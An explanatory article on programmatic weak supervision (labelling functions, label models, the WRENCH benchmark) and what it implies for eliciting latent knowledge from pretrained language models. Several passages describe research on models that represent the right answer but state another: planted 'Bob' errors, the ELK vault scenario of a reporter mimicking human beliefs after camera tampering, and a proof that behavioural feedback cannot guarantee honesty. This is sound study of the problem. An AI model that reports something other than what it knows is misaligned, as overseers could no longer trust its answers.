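# What programmatic weak supervision teaches about eliciting latent knowledge from pretrained models

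## What is programmatic weak supervision, and what does it mean to elicit latent knowledge?

Programmatic weak supervision is a way of training a machine-learning model without labelling its training data by hand. People who know the subject write rough rules, and a program applies them to many unlabelled examples. A statistical procedure then merges the conflicting results into one label per example, and the model learns from those labels. The rules are often wrong, but the trained model is frequently more accurate than the rules that produced its labels.

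Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem from AI safety research. A large language model learns a great deal from text during pretraining, before anyone gives it a particular task, and some of what it learns may never show in its answers. Elicitation means getting a model to use or report abilities and knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it new ones. This is hardest when the model may know more than the people questioning it, because they can't supply reliable labels to train it with. As in programmatic weak supervision, the model then has to learn from supervision that contains mistakes.

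### Labelling film reviews with rules

Suppose we want to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The first step is to write labelling functions. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh et al., 2022) defines a labelling function as any function that takes an example and either returns a label or abstains. It may be a few lines of code, a database lookup, another trained model or a person.

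Suppose there are four of them. One votes "positive" whenever a review contains "superb" or "masterpiece". Another votes "negative" on "boring" or "waste". A third looks for whole expressions, such as "watch it again" or "want my money back". The last is an off-the-shelf sentiment tool such as TextBlob, which the survey mentions for just this job (with a warning that such tools produce noisy labels), and which here abstains when its score is close to neutral. On three invented reviews the votes might fall like this:

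| Review | Praise words | Complaint words | Expressions | Sentiment tool | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb. I will watch it again." | positive | abstains | positive | positive | positive |
| "A superb cast cannot rescue a boring script." | positive | negative | abstains | negative | negative |
| "I looked at the clock four times before the interval." | abstains | abstains | abstains | abstains | no label |

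The functions cover two of the three reviews. Coverage is the share of examples on which at least one function votes.

A label model merges the votes. The simplest kind is majority voting. More elaborate label models estimate how reliable each function is, using only how the votes agree and disagree, and give the more reliable functions more weight. They usually output a probability, such as a 30% chance that the second review is positive. A label like this, which is used for training but may be wrong, is called a pseudolabel.

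The last step is to train the student, which weak-supervision papers call the end model. The training loss can account for the label model's uncertainty. For the second review, it would be 0.3 times the student's loss if the label were "positive", plus 0.7 times its loss if the label were "negative". This pushes the student toward an uncertain prediction on that review and a confident one on the first, where the votes agree.

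The student takes the whole review as input, while each rule checks for only a few words, so the student can learn from words that no rule checks. If other reviews that mention clocks and watches also contain "boring", the student can learn that looking at the clock is a sign of a negative review, and can then classify the third review, on which every rule abstained. Good performance on examples that received no pseudolabel is called coverage expansion. The student may also predict a different label from a wrong pseudolabel on a covered review, because the rest of the text supports the other label. This is called pseudolabel correction.

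The film-review task is one of the 22 datasets in *WRENCH*, a weak-supervision benchmark (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021). It has 20,000 training reviews, 2,500 test reviews and five crude labelling functions, four based on keywords and one on expressions. The merged votes of the five functions were right on 70.96% of the test reviews. The best student trained on merged votes reached 88.86%, about 4.4 points below the 93.25% reached by a language model trained on the true labels.

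### Where the method came from

Stanford researchers Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced the approach in *Data Programming*, in response to hand-labelled training sets having become the expensive part of machine learning, especially when the labeller had to be an expert. Two labour-saving methods were already in use. Distant supervision matches text against an existing database of facts and treats the matches as labels, and crowdsourcing pays many non-experts to label the same items. Data programming expressed both as labelling functions and added a probabilistic model to resolve conflicts between the functions' labels.

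The paper also gave a theoretical reason to expect data programming to reduce hand-labelling. To bring a model's expected loss down to a small number ε, standard supervised methods need a number of hand-labelled examples that grows roughly as 1/ε². Data programming needs about as many examples, but they can be unlabelled, and the number of rules stays fixed. The simplest version of this guarantee rests on strong assumptions, including conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one rule's vote doesn't help predict another's. Rules that people write in practice often violate this assumption, and the paper also models dependencies among them.

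Snorkel followed in 2017 and turned the idea into a working system that covers every step from writing rules to training a model. In its plain-language account of the project, the Stanford AI Lab wrote that conventional training sets take person-months or years to build, and that the work may have to be repeated. For example, if a company that sorts reviews into positive and negative adds a neutral category, people must relabel the old data. With labelling functions, someone edits the rules and runs them again.

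In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) tested the claim with a user study. Subject-matter experts who wrote labelling functions built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than what seven hours of hand labelling produced. Seven hours is a modest baseline, and Snorkel's models performed slightly worse, by 3.60% on average, than models trained on large hand-curated training sets. The paper also gives a good real example of coverage expansion, from a task of finding statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. All 33 labelling functions abstained on a sentence describing myasthenia gravis appearing after a patient received magnesium, but the neural network trained on the functions' merged votes classified it correctly.

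### Knowledge that a model has and does not report

Many student models in weak supervision are now pretrained language models, including the one that did best on the film reviews. Such a model is trained on a vast amount of opinionated prose before it is trained on any pseudolabels, so it may already have learned what a bad review sounds like. The pseudolabels may then do little more than indicate which of the model's many existing distinctions the user wants.

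A pretrained model can hold useful information and still fail to give it when asked. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, found a mild form of this when they used language models to generate votes for a weak-supervision system. Asking a model directly whether a web comment was spam often worked less well than combining its answers to several narrower questions, such as whether the comment asks the reader to do something. They wrote that large models "know more than they realize". The models could answer the narrower questions but did not put the answers together, and nothing suggests they were concealing information.

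*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides a clearer example. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, so a model can represent the right answer while stating a different one. However, the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew what to look for, and the study doesn't show how often such gaps arise without being planted.

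These are instances of latent knowledge, which is information that a pretrained model represents internally but does not reliably state or act on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gave the general problem of extracting this knowledge its present form. The report explains the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and actuators. At its core is a predictor that takes the view from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out action sequences whose videos look good to them.

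Some plans lead to a video of a diamond sitting safely on its pedestal because someone has tampered with the camera. The people rating the video cannot tell, but the predictor's internal computation must reflect the tampering somewhere in order to predict what the camera will show. Christiano and his co-authors propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy situations, where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that its answers will stay truthful in situations people cannot follow. But it might instead learn to report what a person watching the video would believe, which gives the same answers in the easy situations.

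More precisely, the task is to modify a model and its training procedure so that the new model also answers questions. The new model must run about as fast as the old one, take similar resources to train and do the original job about as well. Above all, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. The report's standard is a method that works in the worst case, however the model reasons internally. But the report limits the task to "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which would have a clear answer for anyone who could see what was going on.

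Much depends here on what "know" means, and the report does not define it formally. It offers informal signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and thereby helps the model do well at its original task. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is enough because the failures they discuss are clear-cut, so there is no need to settle borderline cases. That is reasonable for thought experiments, but an experimenter with an actual network needs something to measure.

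*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" in another sense. It formalizes the problem with causal diagrams and calls a fact latent when the party asking the questions cannot observe it. The party answering may observe the fact or may only be better at inferring it. In the paper's example, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator. Both have the same data, but the operator cannot interpret the cloud of points, while the drone's software can use it to estimate the shape and distance of nearby objects. In the hard case, a fact is latent in both senses, because the model represents it without stating it and the person asking has no other way to find out.

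### A measure of what weak labels recover

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a way to experiment on the problem with existing models. A small language model stands in for the fallible human and labels examples, and a much larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The small model is the weak supervisor, a term that covers any source of labels less accurate than the student could be. The student usually outperformed its supervisor, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. The paper describes this set-up as a special type of weakly supervised learning and argues that the supervisor only needs to elicit what the strong model already knows, not teach it anything new.

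The study defines a metric called performance gap recovered (PGR) to score the outcome. PGR is calculated from the accuracies of the weak supervisor, the student, and a "ceiling" model, which is the same strong model trained on true labels.

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In the film review example, the merged votes are the weak supervisor. The student gained 88.86 − 70.96 = 17.90 points over them, and training on true labels gained 93.25 − 70.96 = 22.29 points. The PGR is 17.90 / 22.29, or about 0.80.

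That figure is somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues compared 83 classification methods and listed the best, and because the winning student had an extra round of self-training on unlabelled reviews that the ceiling model did not. On another of their datasets, spam comments on YouTube, the best student scored 98.00% against a ceiling of 97.52%, which puts its PGR above 1, so the "ceiling" is a reference point rather than a strict limit. Burns and colleagues describe it as corresponding intuitively to everything the strong model knows, but training on true labels may also teach a model things it did not know, and PGR cannot separate this new knowledge from what the model already had.

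### What corresponds to what

| Programmatic weak supervision | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|
| Labelling function | Cheap oversight signal, such as a hurried human judgment or a small model's label |
| Label model | Any procedure that pools several such signals; with a single supervisor there is none |
| Student | Strong pretrained model |
| Examples on which every function abstains | Questions on which no overseer has a reliable opinion |
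| Test set with true labels | Answers that nobody can check |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. Weak supervision trains models without hand labels, but it usually still needs some for other purposes. Snorkel's designers assume a small labelled set for developing the rules and another, kept hidden, for the final test. People can use these labels to see when the method has failed. On a WRENCH task that sorts questions into six classes, for instance, the best weakly supervised student reached 82.36%, compared with 96.68% for training on true labels, and this gap could be measured only because somebody had labelled the questions. A user who finds such a gap can write better rules or collect more labels. The people watching the vault's camera can't find or fix errors this way, because their own judgment is in doubt. PGR has the same limitation, because computing it requires true labels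 both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that no such labels will exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Their experiments simulate that situation by withholding true labels from the student, although the experimenters have them.

The other important difference is in the student model. When a review classifier marks a hostile review as positive, the natural explanation is that it has not learned the distinction well enough, and the remedy is better labels or a better model. When a strong pretrained model gives a wrong answer, it may lack the information, or it may have the information and report something else. Researchers who work on this problem distinguish truthfulness, meaning that a model's statements are true, from honesty, meaning that its statements match its beliefs. Weak supervision has needed only truthfulness, which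 a test set measures.

Honesty is harder to secure by the same means. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. So a perfect record on the questions people can check does not guarantee honest answers to the rest. Training on such feedback might still produce honest models most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out methods that examine the network's internals.

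## How can the accuracy of heuristic labels be estimated without true labels?

A label model can estimate each labelling function's accuracy from the votes alone, because accurate functions tend to agree. Two functions that are both usually right will usually give the same answer, whereas a function that guesses at random between two classes agrees with any other only about half the time. This method works only if the functions agree because they are right.

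Suppose three labelling functions, A, B and C, vote on whether each film review is positive or negative. A is right on 90% of reviews, B on 80% and C on 70%. Half of the reviews are positive, each function is as accurate on positive reviews as on negative ones, and the functions make their mistakes independently. There are four patterns of agreement: all three functions agree, or one of A, B and C disagrees with the other two.

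| Votes | Share of reviews | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 98.8% |
| A and B against C | 23% | 93.9% |
| A and C against B | 15% | 84.0% |
| B and C against A | 11% | 50.9% |

Counting the votes gives the second column. A label model uses it to estimate the third, which depends on how accurate the functions are. In the second row, for instance, A and B are right and C is wrong on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 21.6% of all reviews, while A and B are wrong and C is right on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.4%. Together these make up 23.0% of reviews, and the majority is right on 21.6/23.0 = 93.9% of them.

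### Dawid and Skene's model of annotator error

Statisticians faced this problem in medicine long before labelling functions existed. Several clinicians would assess the same patient and disagree, and no one would ever learn the right answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a model for estimating each observer's error rates in such cases. They developed it for patient records, but it also suits diagnostic tests, according to the user's guide to Stan, a statistical programming language.

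*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the model using two groups of unknown numbers. The prevalences, written π, are the shares of patients in each true class. The error matrices, one per rater, give the probability of each possible rating for each true class. A doctor who recognises 95% of ill patients and wrongly diagnoses 20% of healthy ones has a matrix with the rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.80). Because each class has its own row, the model can represent a doctor who is more accurate with one class than another.

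The model treats each patient's true class as a random draw from the prevalences. Each rater's rating is then a random draw from the row of that rater's matrix for the true class. Since nobody knows the true class, the probability of a patient's ratings is a sum over all the classes it could be:

P(ratings of one patient) = Σₖ πₖ × (product over raters of the probability of that rater's rating, given class k)

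Multiplying this over all patients gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of ratings. Multiplying the raters' probabilities together assumes conditional independence, so it would be wrong if one rater's mistake made another's more likely.

Dawid and Skene looked for the prevalences and error rates that maximize the likelihood. They could have estimated the error rates by counting if the true classes were known. Since they weren't, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The E-step uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each class for each patient from the current error rates. The M-step then recomputes the error rates by counting, treating those probabilities as fractional true labels.

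For the three film-review functions, estimation can start by treating the majority vote as the truth, assuming for simplicity that the classes are balanced and that each function has a single accuracy. A disagrees with the majority on 11% of reviews, B on 15% and C on 23%, so the first estimates are 89%, 85% and 77%. The order is right, but the estimates for B and C are too high because each helped to form the majority it was scored against. The E-step then replaces the majority labels with probabilities. Where B and C outvote A, the probability that they are right falls from 1 to 0.70. Scoring the functions against these probabilities gives 87.8%, 82.4% and 72.4%, and two rounds later the estimates are 88.1%, 81.4% and 70.6%. With plenty of reviews, they continue to move slowly towards 90%, 80% and 70%.

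The EM algorithm is less reliable with little data, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". Pullin and colleagues point out that it often returns error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom believable, and that Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper contains examples. Pullin and colleagues' software adds a prior belief about every rater, equivalent to about eight imaginary earlier ratings of which 60% were correct. This pulls extreme estimates towards plausible values, but it also builds in an assumption that raters do better than a coin flip.

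### The generative model of data programming

A rule differs from a clinician in that it has nothing to say about most examples. In *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues therefore gave each labelling function two numbers: β, the probability that it votes at all, and α, the probability that its vote is right when it does. If the true label is Y, function i votes for Y with probability βᵢαᵢ, votes for the other class with probability βᵢ(1 − αᵢ), and abstains with probability 1 − βᵢ. For two equally common classes, the probability of a whole row of votes together with the true label is

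P(votes, Y) = ½ × (product over functions of whichever of these three probabilities applies)

Data programming again uses maximum likelihood to fit the α's and β's. Summing over the two possible labels removes the unknown Y, and stochastic gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps to make the observed votes more probable. Ratner and colleagues note that when the functions are independent, this is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model. However, crowdsourcing typically involves many workers who each label a few items, while data programming runs a fixed set of functions over every item.

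Once the accuracies are known, the same formula gives the label probabilities. For example, "A superb cast cannot rescue a boring script" gets one positive vote, two negative votes and an abstention. If the label is positive, one vote is right and two are wrong, and if it is negative, the reverse is true. If every function has an accuracy of 70%, the odds of negative to positive are therefore 0.7/0.3, which gives the 30% chance that the sentence is positive.

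The abstention cancels out of that calculation because this version of the model makes abstaining equally likely for both classes. That assumption is doubtful for keyword rules. A rule that votes "positive" on "superb" will abstain more often on negative reviews, so an abstention is weak evidence that the review is negative. The rule also never votes "negative", which a single accuracy for both classes can't represent. The paper's more general version adds terms that allow for both effects.

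A more practical worry is that the functions may overlap too rarely, since their accuracies can be learned only from examples that receive more than one vote. The paper's simplest guarantee covers functions that each vote on 30% to 50% of examples and are right 80% to 90% of the time, ranges it describes as roughly consistent with experience. Yet in the paper's own news application, 40 functions together covered only 29.39% of the examples, and just 1.38% of examples received more than one vote. The dataset was so large that this still left about 95,000 examples to learn from, but a small project with equally sparse rules would have very few.

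### Solving for accuracy with three functions

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed that for two classes the accuracies can be calculated directly from a formula, without iteration. The derivation is short and shows exactly what information agreement between heuristics provides.

Write each vote v as +1 or −1, and the true label Y as +1 or −1 too. The product v·Y is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is the share of right votes minus the share of wrong ones:

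a = E[v·Y] = 2 × accuracy − 1

For A, B and C this gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the classes are balanced and each function is equally accurate on both classes, a is the correlation between a function's votes and the true labels Y. Nobody can compute a directly because Y is unknown.

The product of two votes needs no Y. It is +1 when A and B agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. And because Y² = 1, inserting Y twice changes nothing:

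v_A·v_B = (v_A·Y)(v_B·Y)

If whether A is right is independent of whether B is right, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[v_A·v_B] = a_A × a_B

So something anyone can measure equals the product of two unknowns. One such equation isn't enough to find either, but three functions give three equations. In the example A and B agree on 74% of reviews, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, so that

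- a_A × a_B = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48
- a_A × a_C = 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32
- a_B × a_C = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a_A = 0.8 and A's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%. The same steps give a_B = 0.6 and a_C = 0.4, so B's accuracy is 80% and C's is 70%.

With real data the counts are noisy. On 1,000 reviews, the figure of 0.24 for B and C could easily be off by 0.03, which alone would move the estimate for A to 87.7% or 92.8%. The problem is worse for weak functions, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. With more than three functions there are many possible triplets, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the resulting estimates. Using one randomly chosen triplet per function instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average. Their system, FlyingSquid, also keeps abstentions separate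 from votes, and replacing abstentions with random votes lowered performance by 25.6 points. FlyingSquid improves on earlier label models mainly in speed. On tasks with simple structure, it estimated the parameters about 170 times faster on average.

The next step is to use the accuracies to combine the functions' votes into a label for each review. If the classes are balanced and the errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives a weighted vote, in which the weight of a function with accuracy p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The weights are 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C. B and C together outweigh A, by 2.233 to 2.197, so any two functions outvote the third, and the weighted vote is the same as the majority vote on every review. It is right on 50.4 + 21.6 + 12.6 + 5.6 = 90.2% of them, only slightly more than the 90% that A gets right alone.

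So in this example, estimating accuracies doesn't change any labels, but it adds the third column of the table. Majority voting treats the reviews on which B and C outvote A like any others. The label model puts the chance that B and C are right at 50.9%, so a student trained on probabilities can mostly ignore those reviews. The next section discusses whether this makes for a better student.

### When two functions make the same mistakes

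Now replace B, the 80% function, with an exact copy of C. This is less artificial than it sounds. Two people may write the same keyword rule, or two classifiers may have learned from the same data. A and C still agree on 66% of reviews, so the product for A and C is 0.32, and so is the product for A and the copy. But C and its copy always agree, which makes their product 1. The triplet formula gives

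- a_A² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1, so a_A = 0.32 and A's estimated accuracy is 66%
- a_C² = 0.32 × 1 / 0.32, so a_C = 1 and C's estimated accuracy is 100%, as is the copy's

The label model now estimates that A, the best function, is the worst, and that C and its copy are perfect. The combined label is therefore always C's vote, which is right on 70% of reviews. Majority voting produces the same labels, since C and its copy always outvote A, but it doesn't mark them as certain. The label model assigns each label a probability of 100%, even though C and its copy are right only about 21% of the time when they contradict A.

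The votes would have exactly the same distribution if C really were perfect and A really were right on 66% of reviews. Maximum likelihood with the same independence assumption, which Dawid and Skene's method and basic data programming both use, would give the same wrong answer as the triplet formula, because that answer fits the votes perfectly. Collecting more reviews would not help. Most of Fu and colleagues' bound on the trained student's error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows, but the part that measures the mismatch between the label model's assumptions and the real data does not.

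An estimate of exactly 100% would at least make a careful user suspicious, but partial copying produces estimates that look ordinary. Suppose the second function follows C on a random half of the reviews and votes independently, also with 70% accuracy, on the other half. The product for this pair is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58, and the formula estimates the accuracy of A at 71% and of the other two at 88%. On the 23.5% of reviews where the two related functions contradict A, the label model assigns a 96% probability to their answer, but they are right only about a quarter of the time.

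### What the votes cannot settle

The copying in the example breaks conditional independence, the assumption these estimates depend on most. Differences in difficulty between items also break it, though less obviously. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that Dawid and Skene's model fits real rating data badly partly because it leaves difficulty out. Suppose three functions are each right on 95% of easy reviews and 55% of hard ones, and half of the reviews are hard. Each is right 75% of the time overall. Even without copying, a mistake by one suggests that the review is hard, which makes mistakes by the others more likely. The average product for any pair is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41 instead of the 0.25 that independence would give, so the triplet formula puts all three accuracies at 82%. Han and colleagues give each item its own parameters, including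 one for difficulty, so that difficulty can account for some of the agreement. These extra parameters usually have to be estimated from only a handful of ratings per item.

The triplet equations also leave the sign of a undetermined, because they fix only a². If 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 solve them, so do −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, which describe three functions that are usually wrong. Both solutions fit the same votes, but in the second every "positive" means "negative". FlyingSquid uses the solution in which the functions are better than chance on average. Knowing that one function beats chance would also fix the signs of all the others. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, observe that some assumption about quality is unavoidable, because no method can beat random guessing for arbitrary votes and arbitrary true labels. They assume only that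 within each class most functions vote for the right label more often than for the wrong one. Many labellings of a dataset usually meet that condition, and in theory the best estimate is the average of all of them.

This assumption is safe for film reviews, because somebody who understands reviews wrote the rules. It is much less safe for questions that the supervisors themselves don't understand. When a misconception is widespread, most people do worse than chance on the question, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look well supported. The example with copies of C also shows that beating chance isn't sufficient, since all three functions in it did so.

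Class balance is used in two places, the first of which is computing the final label. If only 10% of reviews are positive, a review starts with log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 before anyone votes. A positive vote from A, with its weight of 2.20, raises the log-odds to 0, which is a 50% probability of being positive. A label model that wrongly assumed balanced classes would give the same review a 90% probability. Real tasks can be far more imbalanced. In one of Fu and colleagues' video tasks, finding interviews with the politician Bernie Sanders in television news, only 3% of the examples were positive. Their method takes the class balance as an input from the user, although other methods can estimate it from the votes.

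Second, the derivation above assumed that each function is equally accurate on both classes. Three functions that vote "negative" on every review satisfy conditional independence trivially, because their votes never vary. They also always agree, so the formula rates all three as perfect, although their votes contain no information. Fu and colleagues give a variant that estimates a separate accuracy for each class. It still has a closed-form solution, now a quadratic one, but requires knowing the class balance.

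### Telling the model about the dependencies

The natural remedy for copied errors is to model them. Ratner and colleagues let users draw a graph of which labelling functions are related and how. For example, two functions may be near-duplicates, or one may be written to correct another's mistakes. For near-duplicates, the model has an extra term that raises the probability of their votes matching, whatever the true label. The agreement between C and its copy can then be explained by this term instead of by their accuracy. Supplying such dependencies raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names in text.

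Declaring the copy still doesn't let us recover the accuracies in the three-function example. Once C and its copy count as related, only two independent sources remain, which leaves one equation, a_A × a_C = 0.32, for two unknowns. The true values of 0.8 and 0.4 satisfy it, but so do 0.4 and 0.8. Fu and colleagues offer a fallback for this case that compares how often a function votes "positive" with how common positive examples are, but it fails when the classes are balanced.

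Adding another independent function helps. If B is brought back, so that A, B, C and the copy of C all vote, the triplets give conflicting estimates. A's estimated correlation is 0.8 from any triplet that includes B, and 0.32 from the triplet with both copies. Taking the median gives the right value for A but not for C, because two of C's three triplets also contain its copy, and its median is still 1. If the user declares the dependency, the method skips the triplets that contain both copies, and every remaining triplet gives the right answer.

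Somebody therefore has to know the dependencies, and Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that users generally find them hard to specify. Researchers have tried to automate the job in two ways. Some methods search the votes for agreement that a single hidden label can't explain, such as the contradiction between triplets above. These methods need enough independent functions to expose the contradiction, and A, C and the copy alone don't produce one. Another method analyses the source code of the labelling functions to infer which ones are related. This suits short programs, but a human judgment or a large neural network has no comparable code to analyse. Neither approach easily solves the problem when the labelling functions are language models with similar training, a case discussed in a later section.

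Richer models also need more data and computation. Fu and colleagues' bound on the error of the estimated parameters grows with the square root of the number of functions when all are independent, and in proportion to the number of functions when some are not. Ratner and colleagues had to use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly simulates votes from the current model, at each step of fitting. They describe this as a computational penalty, and FlyingSquid was designed partly to avoid it.

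### Intervals instead of a single estimate

Another approach is to express the uncertainty as an interval, without assuming anything about how one function's errors relate to another's. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate of each function's error rate, with a margin for how far off the estimate might be. It then considers every assignment of label probabilities to the examples that is consistent with those error rates. For any group of examples, the lowest and highest share of positives among these assignments form the interval.

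The example of the copied function shows what this achieves. Suppose we know the error rates exactly: 10% for A, and 30% for C and its copy. A and C disagree on 34% of reviews, and on each of those exactly one of them is wrong. Given the error rates, it must be A on 7% of all reviews and C on 27%. A votes "positive" and the copies vote "negative" in half of the disagreements, or 17% of all reviews. The error rates don't determine how many of A's mistakes in the disagreements fall in this half. If all of them do, 10/17 or 59% of these reviews are positive, and if none do, 100% are. The interval from 59% to 100% contains the true figure of 79%, whereas the triplet method would have estimated 0%.

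Álvarez and colleagues prove that if the margins on the error rates hold with, say, 95% probability, then the intervals are correct for every group and every label at once with at least that probability. A user can therefore notice something odd in one group and then examine a smaller group inside it without weakening the guarantee. Users can also check another label model's output against the intervals. In the paper's illustration, the interval is 50% to 70% for examples that a model labels with more than 90% confidence, so the model's confidence is unjustified.

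The drawback is that this method needs estimates of the error rates, which in the experiments came from 100 randomly chosen examples with true labels. The standard error is then about 3 percentage points for A's error rate and 4.6 for C's. Using these as the margins widens the interval in the example to 37%–100%, which no longer shows whether A or the copies are more often right. Still, intervals based on standard errors contained the true proportion in all of the paper's experiments, and adding labelling functions made them narrower. Knowing one function's error rate also limits what the others can be. If A is wrong on 10% of reviews and disagrees with C on 34%, C must be wrong on between 24% and 44%.

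The intervals describe groups and give little information about individual examples. For any single review on which A and C disagree, the interval is 0% to 100%, because that review could always be one of A's few mistakes. The sample of true labels also has to represent the examples that the functions vote on. Someone can get such a sample for film reviews by reading 100 of them in an afternoon, but there is none for questions that no one can check, so error rates measured on easier questions would have to be used instead.

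## Does a better way of combining heuristics give a better trained model?

A better label model usually makes little difference to the student. In benchmarks, students trained on majority votes have done about as well on average as students trained on the output of more elaborate label models, and often better. What the student learned in pretraining and the true labels that experimenters used along the way have both mattered more.

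### Label models against majority voting

The WRENCH benchmark suits this question because it keeps the data and labelling functions fixed while varying the other parts. Zhang and colleagues used six label models to merge the labelling functions' votes on 14 classification datasets, then trained several kinds of student on each set of merged labels. The table gives average test scores, using accuracy for some datasets and F1 for others. In the first column, the label model classifies the test examples by itself. The other two columns cover only the ten text datasets, and the student is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, trained on the label model's probabilities. The last column adds COSINE, a form of self-training in which the model trains further on its own confident predictions.

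| Label model | No student | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 73.6 | 78.7 |
| Majority vote, adjusted for class frequency | 53.4 | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| MeTaL (Snorkel's later default) | 58.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| Dawid and Skene | 53.4 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| Data programming | 55.5 | 67.1 | 72.8 |
| FlyingSquid | 45.0 | 47.9 | 53.9 |

Majority voting had the best average with every kind of student in the study, although MeTaL beat it by 1.5 points when there was no student. Adding COSINE raised majority voting's average by about 5 points. Majority voting left plenty of room for improvement, since on the nine text datasets with true training labels, RoBERTa averaged 90.7 when trained on those labels and 79.4 when trained on majority votes.

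Majority voting was part of the single best method on only one of the 14 datasets, and five other label models were each part of the best method on at least one. On the question-sorting task, for instance, data programming led to 82.4% accuracy and majority voting to 78.0%. So a better label model often exists for a given dataset, but identifying it requires true labels. Majority voting still does well on average, largely because it rarely fails badly. More than half of data programming's deficit in the last column comes from one dataset of text-message spam, where its student scored 64.2 and majority voting's scored 96.8.

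Later label models have improved on majority voting when only the merged labels are scored. Wu and colleagues' model averaged 69.0 on the same 14 datasets, against 65.0 for majority voting. But 2.4 of those 4 points come from a single dataset, which uses 83 rules to predict income from census records.

The other expected benefit of a label model is that it produces probabilities, which indicate how certain each label is. Training RoBERTa on these probabilities instead of definite labels raised its score by an average of 0.7 points with MeTaL and 2.9 with data programming. Majority voting can also supply probabilities, from the share of votes each class receives. Using them added only 0.3 points, but RoBERTa still scored higher with majority voting than with either label model.

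### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The three film-review functions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% show why estimated weights change the merged labels so little. When all three vote, weighting can change the result only if one function outweighs the other two combined, and A, the most accurate, falls just short. If A were right 95% of the time, it would outweigh B and C, so the weighted vote would always follow A and the merged labels would be 95% accurate, compared with 92.1% for majority voting. Even then, the two methods would disagree on only 8.5% of reviews, and majority voting would be right on a third of those.

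Weighting can help more when functions abstain, because abstentions create ties. Suppose B abstains, and A (at 90% again) and C disagree. Majority voting can only guess, while a weighted vote follows A and is right 79% of the time. If each function votes on a random half of the reviews, using the correct weights gets an extra 2.5% of all reviews right. The gain falls to 0.2% if each votes on only 10%, because two functions rarely vote on the same review, and to zero if all three vote on every review.

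Ratner and colleagues found that this pattern holds generally when they analysed Snorkel. Weighting helps most when examples receive a moderate number of votes. With very few votes there are hardly any conflicts to settle, and with very many the majority is almost always right anyway, provided that the functions are better than chance on average and make independent errors. In five applications, weighting improved the accuracy of the merged labels by 0.1 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was on radiology reports, which received 2.3 votes each on average. A chemistry task and a health-records task both averaged 1.2 votes per example but gained 0.1 and 2.8 points respectively, so the number of votes alone doesn't determine the gain. Snorkel therefore calculates the most that weighting could plausibly gain from how the votes split on each example, and uses majority voting if that is too little.

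These calculations assume that the weights are right, but copied functions can make the weights badly wrong, as with C and its copy. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example, with five copies of a function that is right half the time and five independent functions that are each right 99% of the time. The label model follows the copies, so its merged labels are 50% accurate. Majority voting with random tie-breaking would be about 74% accurate, because when the copies are wrong, the five good functions are usually all right and the vote is tied. However, WRENCH also includes tests with artificially selected rules, and in those the newer label models handled correlated rules better than majority voting did.

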